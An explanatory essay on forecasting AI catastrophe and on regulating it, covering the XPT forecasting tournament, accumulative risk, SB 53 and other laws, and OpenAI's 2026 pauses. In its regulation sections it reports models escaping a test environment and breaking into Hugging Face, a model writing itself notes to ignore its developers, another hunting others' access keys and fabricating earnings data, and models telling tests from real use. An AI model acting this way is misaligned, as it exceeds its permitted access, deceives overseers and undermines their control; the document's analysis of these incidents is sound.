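The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on risk probabilities, AI experts gave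 a median of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. But the experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. It is less puzzling if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs, on questions where no result would soon embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That makes the argument hard to settle soon, because people who expect much the same events up to 2030 will not learn from those events which of them is right about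 2100.

The experts may not have been typical. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement point out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes the risk of extinction very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions also affected the public's estimates. In a separate survey, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in a million", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

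By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

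This is the most direct evidence on this question, and it suggests that success with ordinary forecasts should not make a warning of catastrophe more believable. The evidence is not strong, though. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score, which would hide a modest correlation. Many of the questions were also about subjects unrelated to AI, such as hydrogen and carbon capture.

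The groups did differ on the questions about AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had put the probability of this at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Across four such measures of progress, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts, who knew more about AI and feared it more, underestimated it less.

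The experts' better forecasts on AI may not show that they understood it better or that people should trust their fears more. Experts may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have helped their forecasts on AI and hurt those on climate technology. Climate technology experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove almost twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were more than 30 times too high.

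The surprise about AI progress could still affect estimates of catastrophe in another way. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled if they assumed that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, which would take it above 1.5 per cent. Since AI has advanced faster than they expected, they should presumably think this assumption is more likely than they did in 2022 and, by their own reasoning, raise their estimate of the risk. This argument doesn't require anyone to trust the experts more, because it relies on evidence about the technology and the superforecasters' own conditional estimate.

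Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any score could identify the people worth trusting about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, so she greatly exaggerates the risk of a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better, even with a standard scoring method that heavily penalises confident mistakes. That number assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will ever make.

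The tournament's organisers knew about such problems before it began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

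A newer survey may eventually provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round of its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's population. They also answered questions about a smaller AI disaster, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Because the same people answered all of these, researchers will be able to check whether those who were right about the ordinary harms had been more worried about catastrophe. They could not do this with the cases from before 2022, because most of the people who warned about deepfakes or chatbots never gave probabilities.

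### When ordinary harms add up

So far, catastrophe has meant a single event with its own cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this type decisive and contrasts it with an accumulative type. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely powerful system causes sudden and irreversible disaster, as in the paperclip-maximizer thought experiment. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms gradually weaken the economy, government and public trust, until a shock that society could once have survived causes its irreversible collapse.

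Her example, set in 2040, is a catastrophe that no single AI system intended. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers can get into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

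If catastrophe can happen in this way, ordinary harms are its early stages, and the argument that the two have different causes no longer applies. A forecaster who was right about disinformation and hacking would have been right about part of the process. Researchers could also use the record to judge how fast the process is moving, by checking whether each harm is getting worse and whether it makes other harms harder to deal with.

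The second check is the important one, because the connections between harms matter much more than the number of harms. Suppose a country depends on five systems, such as electricity and banking, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, all five will fail in the same year about once in 10 billion years. But if each failure has a 50 per cent chance of bringing down the next system, until none is left, all five will fail about once in 320 years. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a long list of separate AI harms, even serious ones, would not be evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, which needs cases in which one harm made another worse.

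The record contains a few small examples. One is the "liar's dividend", in which fake videos weaken trust in real ones. The Election Day rumours of 2026, which grew out of real power cuts, resembled her blackout on a small scale, though they later faded. Harms would accumulate only if they did damage faster than people repaired it, and nobody has measured either rate.

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections also helped the world recover, by allowing countries to share the virus's genetic sequence and distribute vaccines within about a year. The example therefore supports the objection about as much as it supports her reply.

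The other objection is that the accumulative process is too complicated to predict. She answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor it, with several bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. Such monitoring would be useful even if she is wrong about collapse, but her hypothesis would still lack a criterion for settling whether it is true. She allows for temporary recoveries and doesn't specify the critical threshold, so twenty years of moderate harms and partial repairs would fit both a slow approach to collapse and a society that is coping.

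Narayanan and Kapoor agree with her that people should worry more about inequality, weaker democracy and the loss of trust than about a superintelligent machine. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also note that her scenario still depends heavily on attackers, whereas they expect the damage to come from companies pursuing their ordinary interests.

### The cases that became famous

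All of these arguments depend on which cases people examine, and the best-known ones are a biased sample. Historians study sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots because they happened and caused a scandal. People mostly forget warnings about harms that never happened. In the example with Bayes' rule, three hits and a miss were evidence because an alarmist would probably have had more misses. If people remember only the hits, a discerning forecaster and an alarmist will both seem to have a perfect record. Since that record is equally likely for both, the estimated probability of catastrophe should stay at 3.0 per cent.

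Sceptics can choose cases in the same way, by citing only elections in which little happened. Incident databases do not solve the problem, because they take their cases from the news and leave out harms that somebody prevented.

No one would be alive to read a record that included human extinction, so the fact that extinction has not happened is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This applies much less to smaller catastrophes. If AI had killed a million people, survivors would know, so the absence of any such event is evidence that the risk has been low so far. It is weaker evidence about the risk from systems far more capable than today's.

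A fairer sample would have to start with the warnings. Researchers could, for example, collect every prediction of harm from AI that a few journals and newspapers published in 2019 and grade them all, including the forgotten ones. They would need to do the same for every article from that year that called a danger exaggerated.

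## Could regulators absorb a catastrophic harm in the same way?

A government can ask whether its usual way of handling AI harms would work on a catastrophe, however likely or unlikely one is. The usual way is slow. Congress took more than seven years to put the FTC in charge of sexual deepfakes, and in the meantime people kept making fakes, victims kept coming forward and legislators learned which laws were too weak. The delay hurt victims, but society could bear it because the harm repeated, the early cases were survivable, victims could complain and people could correct their mistakes.

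### The four conditions

Institutions can standardise how they handle a harm once they have seen many similar cases. A platform that has dealt with a thousand takedown requests can write a sensible form for later ones. Catastrophes, meaning mass death or the lasting loss of human control, would be rare and might have little in common. A procedure that a government wrote after an attack on a power grid might be useless against an engineered virus.

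A disaster that killed a million people would leave most courts and legislatures functioning, and they would probably act faster than they did on deepfakes. A lasting loss of human control over AI, however, might leave no institution able to act.

Complaints work when victims know what happened and can still benefit from reporting it. Survivors of a mass attack might not know that AI had played a part, and their complaints would come too late to help those who died. To prevent such an attack, a regulator needs information before it happens. The companies that build the models have most of that information, so the regulator would have to rely on reports that might incriminate the people filing them.

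Correction depends partly on how a company releases its model. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the model ran on computers OpenAI controlled. But anyone can download an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

A large AI-assisted attack would therefore meet some of the conditions. A permanent loss of control would meet none of them.

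### Trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them. With an existential disaster, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it happens. He also doubted that institutions shaped by ordinary disasters would be suited to doing this.

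The argument is sound for the disasters he defined, but those are a small part of what governments now call catastrophic. California's main law on advanced AI uses the word for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A society can learn a lot from an accident of that size.

Smaller failures may also give warning of very large ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* relies on a similar idea when it asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves. That experience includes an incident OpenAI had disclosed shortly before, in July 2026. Models it was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, had got out of their test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told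 them to target it. The models gained internet access, exploited security flaws and reached a limited amount of private data, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

The six further incidents OpenAI disclosed that September were less dramatic. An unreleased model wrote summaries for its own later use that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Another searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures.

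Such warnings are reassuring only to the extent that people act on them. Suppose, for illustration, that warnings and catastrophes both occur at random and that warnings are ten times as frequent. The chance that a warning comes first is 10 in 11, or 91 per cent. But if only one warning in five leads to a repair that would prevent the catastrophe, useful warnings are just twice as frequent as catastrophes, and the chance that one comes before a catastrophe falls to 67 per cent.

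People can also disagree about what a warning means. Fried and Sabin report that some prominent technologists, including Anthropic's chief executive, saw the Hugging Face break-in as the start of something much worse, while many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Both groups may be right, but a company that only fixed its security would have learned little about why its models tried to break in.

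A period without warnings is not strong evidence of safety either. Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for governments, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call the central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may burden people with rules that are useless or even harmful, and hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

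The dilemma is most acute for the most serious risks. Evidence on fake media and computer security now comes from real cases, but Bengio and colleagues had to rely more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in did not refute this, because OpenAI regained control. However, their evidence only ran to December 2025, and within eight months a company described models that had escaped from a test.

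Comparing costs doesn't settle whether a government should regulate a catastrophic risk. A rule might cost companies $1 billion a year and be meant to prevent a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. It would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by more than one in 10,000. No study could detect a change that small, so the rule's supporters and opponents could reasonably disagree indefinitely.

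One partial solution is a rule that produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes California's law as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. A mistake in an early rule then does less damage, provided that the checks happen and there is time to use the results.

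### Forms for a disaster that has not happened

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, and report "critical safety incidents" to that office. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can sue.

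New York's RAISE Act is similar and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that refuse, as Meta did, must show compliance some other way.

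| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Public framework; report on each new model | Public framework | Framework and model report for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
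| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |

One document can serve several governments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers both California's "catastrophic risks" and the EU's "systemic risks", and uses the European term for both. A catastrophe hasn't happened yet, but there are already named offices, forms, deadlines and penalties for it. By the definition used for fake nudes, it is most of the way to being a routine harm.

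The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of California's reporting forms. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These limits spare the state trivial reports, but they also exclude many near misses, which are the best evidence a regulator can get about a disaster that has not occurred.

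The federal government's approach was less orderly. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result de facto licensing in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

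The federal government had shown that it could use an export law to take a model off the market, but it had no public procedure for deciding when to do so. California had a public procedure but could not order a shutdown.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. New monitoring tools were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they had to pause the training run or test.

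About a month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements since then. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

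OpenAI is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of an activity. Other dangerous industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, offers only initial guidelines. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The first of the four conditions matters here too, since a company training its most capable model yet has no record of that model's behaviour, whereas an aircraft maker can draw on millions of earlier flights.

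The second pause can be read as a failure, because the August measures did not keep a model off the internet, or as a success, because OpenAI noticed and stopped. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of either pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting a safety framework that mostly dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development altogether, and the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing".

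### Ownership or a filing?

Governments have acted early on AI harms before. Texas banned election deepfakes in 2019, before any had mattered much, and Italy acted against Replika before anyone had reported a death linked to a chatbot. But no earlier AI harm had so many offices preparing for it in advance. That lead time is valuable, because a regulator that has spent three years reading frameworks will know whom to call if the harm occurs.

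People also expect a body that owns a problem to act on it, but California's Office of Emergency Services can do little except receive reports. The European Commission comes closer to being an owner because the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has had that power for only four months.

Sceptics reply that companies can file disclosures instead of making their models safe. Companies write the disclosures themselves, and no law sets a standard that a model must meet before release, as *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes of California. A company that promises little in its framework can easily keep its promises. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying. California's fines are also small. For a company with annual revenue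 of $20 billion, the state's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

Events in 2026 favour the sceptics on the American laws. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's reporting rules, and OpenAI described its September disclosures as voluntary. Under its new procedure, OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but staff decide which cases qualify, and harder ones can take longer. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic was based on export law. There is no public evidence that a filing under SB 53 has stopped or changed a training run, and such a case would be the strongest evidence for the optimists.

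A published framework is still useful because an employee, a journalist or a court can compare it with what the company did. Before 2026, no law specifically required a Californian company to follow the framework it had published.

California's officials seem to accept part of the criticism. On 18 November they recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing at every stage and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Most of these proposals would need new laws. California has already created a tier of approved auditors and a register for them, but Moses points out that neither measure requires developers to be audited.

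### The political price of a forecast

In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark offers a reason why governments begin with paperwork. In an essay on "eschatological" AI policy, meaning policy based on the belief that AI could end the world, he imagines a senior official in 2025 who is already thinking about a war in Europe, inflation and terrorist plots. An earnest young expert tells her that "something akin to god is coming in two years", while other experts assure her that AI is mostly hype.

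Every response has a downside for her. Export controls anger a large industry and foreign governments. A new institute takes staff or money from other causes. If she negotiates voluntary commitments, the companies will have more people and better information than she does, and critics will say that the industry has captured her. To pass a law, she must use up favours that she needs for other things, and opponents will examine its effects for years. If everything works, she will have averted a catastrophe that most people never knew about and many others did not believe in, and the expert will tell her that she has done the minimum.

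California's record supports Clark's view. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A less demanding law, SB 53, followed, and it mostly requires disclosure.

The essay leaves out how quickly an incident can make politicians willing to support stronger regulation. Newsom's administration now recommends a shutdown power, two years after he vetoed a bill that contained one, and it cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments. That is encouraging if such warnings come before a catastrophe, but it also means that politicians were still waiting for a first case before they would support the stronger measure.

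### Rules for the ozone layer

Governments have sometimes acted before the worst of a harm arrived. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. No one had yet recorded a wave of skin cancers from thinning ozone when the signatories agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

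The diplomats who negotiated the 1987 Montreal Protocol had more than a forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had worked out that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, and satellite data confirmed the hole. Researchers still disagreed about the cause, and some blamed air currents or solar activity. Aircraft were flying through the hole to measure its chemistry while diplomats finished the treaty. Two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced their first strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

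The protocol is therefore a good precedent for acting before the cause is proven, but a poorer one for acting on theory alone, because the damage was visible and anyone with the right instrument could check it. The treaty also handled the evidence dilemma sensibly by requiring regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 governments used them to move from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out. SB 53 does a little of this by requiring the state to review its definitions every year.

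In other respects AI is a much harder case. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. No substitute exists for a more capable AI model, which companies and governments want for the same abilities that make it dangerous. Inspectors could count tonnes of CFCs, but the risk from a model has no agreed unit. The 1987 treaty was too weak, but ozone loss was gradual enough that governments could strengthen it three years later. Bostrom's chart of risks lists the thinning of the ozone layer as global but "endurable", separate from the disasters he thought would allow no second attempt.
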